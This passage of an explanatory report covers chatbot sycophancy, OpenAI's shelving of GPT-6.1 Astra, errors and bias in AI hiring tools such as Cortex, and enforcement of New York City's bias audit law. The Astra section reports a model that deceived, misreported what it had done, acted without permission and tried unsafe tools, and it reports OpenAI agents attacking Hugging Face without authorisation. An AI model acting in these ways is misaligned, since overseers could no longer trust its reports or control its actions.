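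The same experiment suggests that moderate sycophancy may do less damage than many people expect. The ordinary chatbot moved participants away from their initial leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted it would strengthen those leanings. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect in either direction, so the extra flattery seems to have cancelled the benefit of the advice.

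These tasks were short, however, and OpenAI was most concerned about long personal conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2025 study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in which people who discussed a past conflict with a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair the relationship than people who talked to one designed to avoid sycophancy.

OpenAI still has commercial reasons to please users. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users objected, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observed that even people without delusions can form strong bonds with a model. By October 2025 OpenAI had made ChatGPT's tone warmer again and let users choose its personality. The Decoder reported that the head of ChatGPT told staff that month that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and that it aimed to raise daily use by 5% before the end of the year. A warm tone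 need not be sycophantic, and OpenAI had proposed a choice of personalities as one of its remedies after the rollback. But a company that judges its product by how often people return still has a reason to trust the kind of data that misled it in April.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the power to block a launch

The clearest evidence that behaviour can now block a launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, gives two reasons. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

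Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work, according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI scrapped the release despite the progress, whereas in April 2025 it had let good results on some measures outweigh doubts about behaviour. It had also promised to treat certain problems, including deception, as reasons to block a launch.

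The April decision was harder than the one about GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed formal alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people intend. The April update had passed its formal tests, and the only warning came from testers' impressions. OpenAI promised to block a launch in that situation too, but no public case shows it doing so.

OpenAI may also have had less to lose by waiting. TheZvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI had released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, less than a month earlier and hoped to train later models from the same base. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. But waiting had a downside, because Anthropic released a competing model on the day the news broke.

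Recent security failures may have influenced the decision more than the lessons of 2025 did. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's stricter alignment requirements date from that incident. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

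OpenAI still makes the final decision on whether to release a model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for holding Astra 6.1 back but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product is released. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, has asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The request does not establish that OpenAI's own reviews are inadequate. If the court granted the request, OpenAI could no longer launch a model based only on good user ratings and its own approval.

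## Hiring tools: wrong applicant records and recruiters who follow the ranking

OpenAI could see how millions of people reacted to its update and withdrew it within days. An employer usually learns nothing more about an applicant it rejects, so a faulty hiring tool can keep rejecting good applicants without anyone noticing.

Hiring software often extracts data such as grades and previous jobs from applicants' documents, and may then score or rank the applicants. A recruiter or manager then chooses whom to interview. This human decision is a weak safeguard if the recruiter sees only the extracted data or follows the ranking without reading the application.

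Employers use these tools largely because they get more applications than they can sort (Fortune, 2025). Only 8% of the 1,200 American job seekers surveyed by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, thought that AI screening made hiring fairer.

### How Cortex reads medical graduates' grades

Medical graduates in the United States apply to hospital residency programmes to train in a specialty. Programme directors pay attention to grades from *core clerkships*, the main hospital placements during medical school, but these are hard to compare because schools use more than 40 grading scales. At some schools 5% of students get "honors" in a clerkship, and at others 99.9% do.

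Cortex, from the company Thalamus, is meant to solve this problem. It reads the grades on each transcript using *optical character recognition* (OCR), which turns the image of a page into text. It then shows how each grade compares with other students' grades, so that an "honors" nearly everyone gets looks less impressive than a rare one. Thalamus offered Cortex free to residency programmes for the season that began in autumn 2025, through a partnership with the Association of American Medical Colleges, which runs the national application service.

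Cortex's design left the decisions to people. *AI Transforms Otolaryngology* (Ahmed, Krane and colleagues, 2026), an account of a panel discussion among ear, nose and throat surgeons, says that Cortex does not produce automatic rank lists and that reviewers score applicants on scorecards their own programme wrote. Thalamus' *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025) adds that programmes could not use the extracted grades to filter, sort or automatically reject applicants. Reviewers could also open the original transcript at any time or hide the extracted grades.

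### Wrong grades on the screen

Soon after the season opened, users reported that some grades in Cortex did not match the transcripts. Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) attributes the errors to the software misreading poor-quality or wrongly oriented documents. The official transcripts remained correct and available in the system.

Thalamus had data controls for this kind of error. Before the season, it tested how accurately the software read transcripts and withheld the extracted grades where accuracy was low. As new transcripts arrived, it ran automated checks and manually reviewed a sample from each school. A sample can easily miss an error that affects only a few badly scanned files, which may be how some wrong grades got through.

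Doctors at a national meeting also noticed applicants' grades changing as they looked at them, according to *The Algorithm Ate My Residency (And Other Stories for Employers)*, the law firm Kelley Drye's commentary on an investigation by the magazine WIRED. Thalamus's chief executive told WIRED that the display had got stuck because the user clicked too fast. If he is right, a reviewer could see the wrong grade even when the software had read the transcript correctly.

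According to Futurism, an article in the medical journal *The Laryngoscope* documented "persistent errors" in Cortex, including wrong letter grades, and warned that they could harm both applicants and programmes. That description is hard to reconcile with Thalamus's account of a small number of mistakes, each corrected as soon as the company confirmed it. Neither Futurism nor Kelley Drye reports how many errors the physicians found.

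### What the company's figures measure

After its repairs, Thalamus reported that Cortex was more than 99.3% accurate. It gave no figure for the start of the season, when users were reporting the errors. It also did not say whether the percentage was the share of displayed grades that were correct, the share of transcript grades that the software found, or a combination of the two.

Even a small error rate can affect a fair number of people, because each applicant has several grades. Suppose 0.7% of displayed grades are wrong and an applicant has seven of them. The chance of at least one error is:

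1 − 0.993⁷ = 4.8%

That is about one applicant in 21. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but misreadings probably cluster in badly scanned transcripts. If so, fewer applicants would have an error, but some would have several.

Thalamus also reported that it had received 10 reports of inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer enquiries. Like the complaints about Facewatch, these reports do not give an error rate, because they include only the mistakes that someone noticed. Applicants were best placed to notice errors, but they could not see the grades that Cortex had extracted, and Thalamus advised them not to contact programmes about their transcripts.

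Thalamus said that in every reported case, faculty had identified the correct grade from the official documents. This is limited reassurance, because a reviewer who believed a wrong grade would have had no reason to report it. Thalamus said faculty had also identified the correct grade in the cases its own checks found. Those cases are better evidence because finding them did not depend on a reviewer noticing the error, but the company did not say how many there were.

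Thalamus may still be right that harm was very unlikely. By mid-October only about 10% of residency programmes had used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants. The company also said, based on six years of studying its users, that reviewers normally open the transcript or the school's evaluation letter for other information. If they do, many would see the correct grade. But a reviewer with hundreds of applications may open only the files that look promising on the dashboard, and a wrong grade could make a file look less promising.

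### A time-saving tool that reviewers had to check

Thalamus advertises a 50% increase in screening efficiency on its product page, *Cortex Application Screening*. In 2024, it listed the analysis of grades "without manual review of a transcript" as a key feature of Cortex. In October 2025, it strongly encouraged reviewers to verify everything against the official transcript and pointed out that Cortex displayed a reminder to do so.

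That advice worked as a safeguard only if busy doctors redid the work that the tool was supposed to spare them. If checking an applicant's grades takes two minutes, checking 500 applicants takes almost 17 hours.

Some reviewers also misunderstood what Cortex showed them. Programmes that bought it in earlier years had gone through an introduction to the product, but many of those that received it free in 2025 did not take part fully. Some users thought the percentiles should match the figures in the medical school's evaluation letter, though Thalamus had never intended them to.

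To fix the problem, the company began extracting grades from the evaluation letters as well as the transcripts, ran both documents through three ChatGPT models, and displayed whichever result was more accurate. The letters help because they can be legible even when the transcript is badly scanned. Using three models probably adds less protection, because they may all misread an illegible page in the same way.

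Thalamus also discussed having medical schools send it the grades directly, so that it would not have to extract them from documents. It promised a portal, in time for the season starting in July 2026, where applicants and schools could see and confirm the extracted grades. The people who know the record best and have the strongest reason to correct it would then be able to check it.

Thalamus had chosen not to email applicants about the errors because it did not want to cause "unnecessary panic". It later apologised to those who would have liked to know. By June 2026, a Thalamus web page listed no AI features as in use in Cortex, but still included grade standardisation among the company's uses of AI.

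### One applicant's attempt to find out

WIRED's investigation followed Chad Markey, a student at an Ivy League medical school who applied to 82 residency programmes. He had good grades, at least ten published papers and strong letters of recommendation, but received a surprising number of rejections. He had also taken three leaves of absence because of an autoimmune disease that once left him unable to walk for six months. His record listed the leaves as voluntary, and Markey suspected that Cortex was penalising him for that.

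According to Kelley Drye, he tested the idea by using AI coding tools to reconstruct the software from Thalamus's patents and running it on 6,000 invented applicants. The reconstruction strongly favored applications that gave an accurate medical explanation for a leave over those that cited "personal reasons".

This shows that a system built on Markey's reading of the patents could treat such applicants unfairly, but not that Cortex did. Thalamus denied scoring or ranking any applicants that season, and a patent can describe features that a company never switches on. Kelley Drye nonetheless writes as if the software had rejected him.

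It is also unclear how many of the programmes used Cortex on his application. Five told WIRED that they had not, which leaves 77 unaccounted for. When Markey emailed programme administrators, he received ten offers, presumably of interviews, and he was due to start a psychiatry residency at Columbia University in July 2026. A personal email can help an applicant even when no software was used on the application, so the offers do not prove that the software failed him, although Futurism treats them as proof.

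Markey spent months investigating and still could not establish why the programmes had rejected him. Most applicants have neither the time nor the programming skills to investigate as far as he did.

### What a model learns from past hiring

Cortex's known errors were in the data that reviewers saw. Other tools score applicants, and those scores can be unfair even if every fact in the application is correct.

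The best-known example is a model that Amazon abandoned. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had started building it in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained the model on résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men, and it learned to mark down those containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers corrected its treatment of particular words, but they couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

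Past hiring decisions are a proxy label for ability, just as spending was a proxy for illness in Optum's health-risk score. A model that accurately reproduces those decisions will also reproduce any prejudice in them.

Language models not trained on one company's hiring records can have similar biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) used three such models to rank equally qualified invented applicants for 16 occupations. In comparisons between White and Black men, White men made up about 83% of the top tenth, compared with the half expected from an unbiased ranking. In comparisons with Asian or Hispanic men, they made up between 61% and 77%. These were general-purpose models rather than commercial hiring products, whose makers rarely let outsiders test them.

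### The University of Washington experiment

Most employers that use AI in hiring keep a person involved. Only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review, according to a 2024 Resume Builder survey that Wilson and colleagues cite. The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, wanted to know whether human reviewers would correct a biased recommendation.

The researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. Of the 16 occupations, eight were well-paid jobs the researchers called high-status, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight were poorly paid jobs they called low-status, such as housekeeper and usher.

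For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men had equally good work histories. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose two men from one racial group and one from the other. The résumés indicated race through names and membership of student and heritage groups.

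Each participant made the first choice without AI. For the other three, the researchers wrote recommendations to look like an AI system's output. One set was balanced, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The moderately biased set either copied the rates at which the three language models had preferred White candidates or reversed them. The severely biased set recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

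The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how often participants chose more White candidates than others. The figures in brackets show how often the simulated AI favoured White candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% (50%) | 54% (50%) |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% (74%) | 70% (77%) |
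| Severe bias towards White candidates | 90% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% (26%) | 23% (24%) |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 9% (0%) | 14% (0%) |

Without AI, or with balanced recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices were biased to almost the same degree. When the bias was severe, they resisted a little but still followed it in about 85% to 90% of choices. The direction of the bias made little difference.

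The evidence is strongest for severe bias. For moderate bias, Wilson and colleagues compared people's choices in each condition with choices made without AI and with choices made under balanced recommendations, and three of the eight comparisons were not statistically significant.

Distrusting the system gave participants little protection from its bias. Those who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted their choices by about 45 percentage points when a severely biased system favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs. Those who called the recommendations unimportant shifted by only about 4 points on average when a severe bias matched familiar stereotypes, such as White men for well-paid jobs, but by about 49 points when it ran against those stereotypes. They may have recognised only the familiar kind of discrimination, though this part of the analysis was exploratory.

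A reviewer is more likely to notice a pattern over many decisions, but each participant saw only one moderately biased set of recommendations and one severely biased set. In an earlier experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, cited by Wilson and colleagues, people relied less on a system's recommendations once they noticed its bias. A recruiter who uses the same tool for months might also notice bias, especially if someone keeps a count of whom it recommends.

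### The effect of an implicit association test

Some participants took an *implicit association test* before choosing candidates, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures into pairs of categories, here race and social status. A faster response to one pairing suggests a stronger mental association. Some employers use these tests in unconscious bias training.

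Participants who took the test first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change appeared in low-status jobs instead, where they were about 13 points less likely to favour the Asian men.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that this kind of training could make people more resilient to biased AI, but the evidence is weak. The order of the tasks had a significant effect on the overall difference between high-status and low-status jobs, but no individual comparison was significant. The reported effect also did not depend on what the AI had recommended, so the test may have changed how people chose in general without helping them resist a biased system. 13 points is also small compared with the shift of about 40 points that severe bias caused in high-status jobs.

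Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices. If the effect is real, it may come from being reminded about stereotypes, and a simpler reminder might work just as well.

### Would professional recruiters do better?

The participants earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work and had no stake in the outcome. A manager who will work with the new employee for years has more reason to read carefully. The researchers also discarded 15% of the original decisions because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate, which suggests that some were barely reading. They excluded another 429 decisions because of an error in how often the simulated AI recommended candidates.

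The qualified candidates' résumés were equally good, so a recommendation was a reasonable way to break the tie, and following it did not give the employer a worse hire. The simulated system never recommended the unqualified candidate. The experiment therefore shows how easily reviewers follow biased recommendations when candidates are close, but not whether they would follow a recommendation to pick someone clearly worse.

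In an experiment, Alain Lacroux and Christelle Martin-Lacroux (2022) asked 694 professionals who screen job applications to judge two invented résumés, one of which suited the job better. They said they trusted a human expert's recommendation more than an algorithm's. But when the algorithm recommended the less suitable résumé, they tended to favour that résumé. Professional experience and a visible difference in quality may therefore not be enough to protect recruiters from bad advice.

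That study also used invented candidates, and it did not test racial bias. In the Washington experiment, previous hiring experience made no detectable difference, though few participants were probably full-time recruiters. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier findings are mixed on whether people increase or reduce the bias of the systems they work with, and they call for studies of experienced recruiters at work.

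Recommendations may also be harder to resist in real hiring. The researchers chose the four-minute limit, which gave participants about a minute for each qualified résumé, to match the time pressure that recruiters face. Employers buy screening tools partly to reduce screening time further. Wilson and colleagues mention one company that reported saving more than £1 million and cutting its hiring time by 90%.

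Removing the AI would not guarantee fair decisions, however. In a 2004 study of hiring decisions made without software, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under different names. Those with typically White names received 50% more calls than those with typically Black names. The unaided participants in the Washington experiment showed no such preference, but they knew that researchers were studying their decisions.

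### Workday, Eightfold and who made the decision

When a hiring tool rejects the wrong people, the employer can say it relied on a specialist's product, and the vendor can say its customers make the decisions. Thalamus made the vendor's argument when it called Cortex a reference tool and told reviewers to verify the grades. Both the employer and the vendor can be right, and each has a reason to leave the checking to the other.

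A lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of human resources software, tests whether a vendor can avoid liability this way. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and had got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied, which he took as a sign that no person had read his application.

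Workday replied that it only provides software and that employers control their own hiring. In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in the Northern District of California, allowed the case to continue. She reasoned that Workday could be liable under discrimination law as the employers' agent if they had delegated the screening out of applicants to it, as Mobley alleged.

In May 2025 she let Mobley's age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period, so the group could be very large. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

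Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, another supplier, in a California court in January 2026 over applicants' access to their data. They allege that Eightfold collects information about applicants and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for each person's likely fit with the job. They argue that this makes the score a *consumer report* under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that lets people see and dispute files about them. Eightfold replied that it uses data that applicants or employers provide and does not scrape social media.

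If the court accepted the argument, applicants could check the data behind a score, much as Thalamus has promised to let medical graduates check their grades. A right to correct errors in that data would help less with a model like Amazon's, which could mark a woman down even if her résumé was accurate. Mobley's claim covers that problem better, because discrimination law applies to the outcome of a hiring process as well as the data used in it.

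Employers also have legal reasons to understand their tools. The law firm Kelley Drye warns that a company may struggle to persuade a jury that it had a legitimate reason for a decision it cannot explain. A shared tool also makes it easier for applicants to sue as a group, since they can all challenge the same system. Markey used a New Hampshire privacy law to request his data, and the firm expects more applicants to request theirs.

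These risks may encourage companies to test their tools, but they also discourage them from disclosing the results, because evidence of bias could help a plaintiff. According to Ahmed and colleagues, most AI systems for selecting medical residents lack long-term bias audits and external validation. The surgeons' panel therefore concluded that faculty oversight was essential. If professionals follow recommendations as readily as the experiments suggest, that oversight is a poor substitute for audits and validation.

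### Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed

In the Swedish breast screening trial, researchers could count the cancers that screening had missed, because many were found within two years. An employer can see how well its new employees perform, but it has no equivalent way to find out how well the people it rejected would have performed.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 jobs, and the employer hires the 50 whom a tool ranks highest. A year later, 40 of them are doing well. The PPV is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, and the employer may reasonably be pleased. The tool's sensitivity, the share of good applicants whom it found, depends on a number that nobody knows:

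| Applicants who would have done well | Hired | Missed | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40 | 5 | 80% | 89% |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 80% | 40% |

The employer's records would be identical in both cases. In the second, the 60 people the employer missed could be mostly women, or mostly over 40, and its performance reviews would not show this. If the vendor retrained the tool on those reviews, the new version would still learn nothing about the kinds of people the old one had excluded.

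The employer could find out which case it is in by interviewing some rejected applicants at random. In the second case, about 6% of them would have done well, so 100 extra interviews would include about six good candidates. In the first case, they would probably include none or one. But few managers would want to hold 100 interviews to learn this, and interviews are an unreliable guide to how someone will perform.

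A rejected applicant may also succeed somewhere else. Markey's residency at Columbia will produce a record of how he performs as a doctor, but the programmes that rejected him will learn from it only if they look. Employers in most other fields would find it hard to track the applicants they reject.

Some tests avoid the problem because they don't require data on anyone's later performance. An auditor can compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, as New York City requires for some hiring tools, although equal rates don't show that the tool chose the right people from each group. An employer can also submit the same résumé twice with one detail changed, such as the name or the reason for a gap in employment. If the score changes, the tool is responding to that detail. Markey tried this from outside with a reconstruction of the software, but a vendor or an employer could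 test the real system.

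## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for racial and sex bias. These audits can reveal patterns that no recruiter would see in a single application. A team led by Cornell University has since counted the audits that employers posted, and the New York State Comptroller has audited the city's enforcement of the law.

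### What the law requires

The law calls the software an *automated employment decision tool*. It covers jobs based at least partly in a New York City office, remote jobs tied to one, and employment agencies in the city, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. An employer that uses such a tool must:

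- make sure that an independent auditor has tested it within the past year
- publish a summary of the results, including the number of applicants and the selection or scoring rates for each group
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses.

These duties apply to early screening as well as the final choice, but not to software that looks for people who have not yet applied. The notice must also explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws. The city's guidance does not describe this as a right to opt out, although the law firm DLA Piper does.

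DCWP does not approve auditors. An auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. A vendor can commission an audit of its own product, but the employer is responsible for ensuring that an audit is done.

Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on the results of a bias audit. An employer could publish an audit showing a large disparity and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking anti-discrimination law.

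### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*, which Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* defines for tools that select candidates as:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Auditors must calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. This invented example shows why the combinations matter:

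| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 140 | 28% | 0.93 |
| White applicants | 800 | 240 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.83 |
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |

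Under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Here the ratios for women and for Black applicants are both above 0.8, and only the ratio in the last row is below it. But the auditor is allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If only 15 of the 1,000 applicants had been Black women, the auditor could have left them out of the published table.

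For tools that give scores, the city's rule compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 50, all of them could still be men.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio does not measure accuracy. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1, because it would select from every group at about the same rate. Misread transcripts, like those in Cortex, would not affect the ratio if the errors harmed every group equally.

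New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires the audit to cover race, ethnicity and sex. Auditors may test for more but do not have to. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday concerns age and disability as well as race, so a tool could pass the city's audit and still discriminate in two of the ways he alleges. Cullen (2026) reported in *AI, Telework Highlighted In NYC's New Disability Bias Manual* that the city's civil rights agency updated its disability guidelines in January 2026 to address AI. The update did not add disability to the audit.

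A tool can have a low ratio without being unfair. One comment in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit equates bias with any difference in scores between groups. If 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants hold a licence the job requires, a tool that correctly selects exactly those applicants will have a ratio of 0.67 for women. The ratio is still useful here because it gives the employer a reason to ask whether the job really needs the licence.

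The result also depends on whose data the auditor uses. An employer may rely on an audit that pools records from several users of the same tool if the employer contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose one employer's tool selects 30 of 100 male applicants and 15 of 100 female applicants, a ratio of 0.50. Other employers use the tool on a total of 900 men and 900 women, and it selects 30% of each group. The pooled ratio is 0.95, and the first employer can publish that figure.

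Employers may also limit the data to one period or region if the audit explains why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave other important choices to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell audits, describe software they built to automate these audits. They discuss data reliability and the inclusion of different demographic groups among the issues that other cities should consider.

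### How a human decision can take a tool outside the law

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rule, as summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement. DCWP adopted the rule after two drafts and two public hearings, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023).

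During that process, a commenter asked about a score based 90% on interview ratings and 10% on a machine-learning tool. Under the final rule's wording, that tool would normally be exempt, and a tool with far more influence might be too. For example, an employer could give interviewers' ratings 51% of the weight and a tool's score 49%. The interviewers rate almost everyone 7 or 8 out of 10, while the tool's scores range from 1 to 10. A candidate with an 8 from the interviewers and a 3 from the tool gets 5.6 overall, while another with a 7 and a 9 gets 8.0. The tool's scores determine which candidate ranks higher, although the employer can truthfully say that human judgement counted for more.

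Many employers use no formula. A recruiter sees a ranking, reads some applications and makes a choice. The employer can then say that a person decides, even though the University of Washington experiment suggests that recruiters may largely follow the ranking. DLA Piper rightly advises employers to examine how they use each tool's output in practice, but usually only the employer can do this.

Nominal oversight is a weak safeguard, and under the New York law it may also let an employer avoid the audit. The employer can put a recruiter at the end of the hiring process, and nothing in the law's definition requires the recruiter to have the time or information to disagree with the tool. British data protection rules, by contrast, treat a decision as solely automated if the human involvement isn't meaningful.

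### The Cornell study: 391 employers, 18 audits

The first large check of compliance came less than a year after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. An employer that decides this has nothing to post, so outsiders cannot tell it from one that is ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

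Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have stopped using their tools, decided that the law did not apply, or not published their audits. The study covers the law's first year and does not estimate compliance today.

### The State Comptroller's audit

The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, covered DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

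Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy offers bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. No court or tribunal has confirmed any of them, and one company may account for several. The gap between this count and DCWP's is still large enough to suggest that the department's review was superficial. DLA Piper reports that when judging possible violations, the department neither used its formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews nor consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

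The sample also left out the employers of most concern, those that should have posted an audit and didn't. The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified them as having posted audits, so all of them had made some attempt to comply. Neither the city's count nor the Comptroller's shows how many employers failed to post a required audit.

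DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers but received only two about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Complaints may have been few partly because calls to 311, the city's general information line, did not always reach DCWP. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls, 75% never got there. One caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

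Better call handling would solve only part of the problem. DCWP's guidance asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool and details of any notice they received. An applicant whose employer gave no notice is unlikely to know that a tool was used, let alone its name, so the worst violations are among the least likely to produce a complaint.

### The city's reply and what changed in 2026

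In June 2025, before the Comptroller reported, DCWP told the City Council that it had not received many complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". In its reply to the Comptroller, it said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The department had received two complaints in two years and conducted few investigations of its own, so it would have had little such evidence even if violations were common.

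Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, staff training, better tracking, technical advice for its reviews, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also would not commit to fully investigating the possible violations the Comptroller had found, though it might look at some of them.

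DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more staff. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a November review by the law firm WilmerHale, reports plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450 and to create a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The new division could remedy the lack of technical expertise. The review describes a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay, but it mentions Local Law 144 only as an example of the laws DCWP enforces and describes no penalty under it.

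On 1 October 2026, DCWP and two other city agencies said in a policy statement that a company that breaks the law "cannot avoid responsibility" by relying on an algorithm, according to The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). This rebuts employers that blame their software, but it does not address the argument that the software falls outside the law because a person made the decision.

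The definition of a covered tool seems unlikely to change soon. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which lists the rules it plans to make between July 2026 and June 2027, includes no change to the hiring-tool rule. DCWP can also propose rules that aren't on the list, as it did in October with a rule on customer service chatbots. In August 2026, the department's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed the three kinds of violation that people can report and linked to an online complaint form. The page still linked to the 2023 guidance.

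A City Council bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office within DCWP to handle complaints about AI and recommend enforcement, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). The bill was still in committee in June. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect hiring and work, but only for city employees.

### Does publication put pressure on employers?

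Supporters of the law can argue that publication works even when the city does little. An employer that must post its impact ratios has a reason to fix or drop a tool before applicants, journalists and lawyers see a bad result. Publication also lets outsiders check the work. The companies had posted their audits, so the Comptroller's staff could question 17 items that the city had mostly passed.

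A bad audit result has carried more legal risk since December 2025, when New York State amended its human rights law to recognise disparate impact expressly, so applicants do not have to prove that an employer intended to discriminate. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns employers about the risk of continuing to use a tool when data show a disparity. An employer can defend the tool by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, and that a less discriminatory practice would not meet the same need.

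But the same risk gives employers a reason not to publish, since the city can penalize a missing audit only if it notices. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, which would matter to most employers if they expected to pay it. DLA Piper suggests that companies consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which would generally keep the findings confidential. Such a review may lead a company to correct a faulty audit, but the public would not learn what was wrong with it.

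Illinois relies less on publication. Since January 2026, its human rights law has expressly prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Such a ban applies to the outcome, but enforcing it still requires detecting the discrimination, which is hard without the figures an audit would provide.

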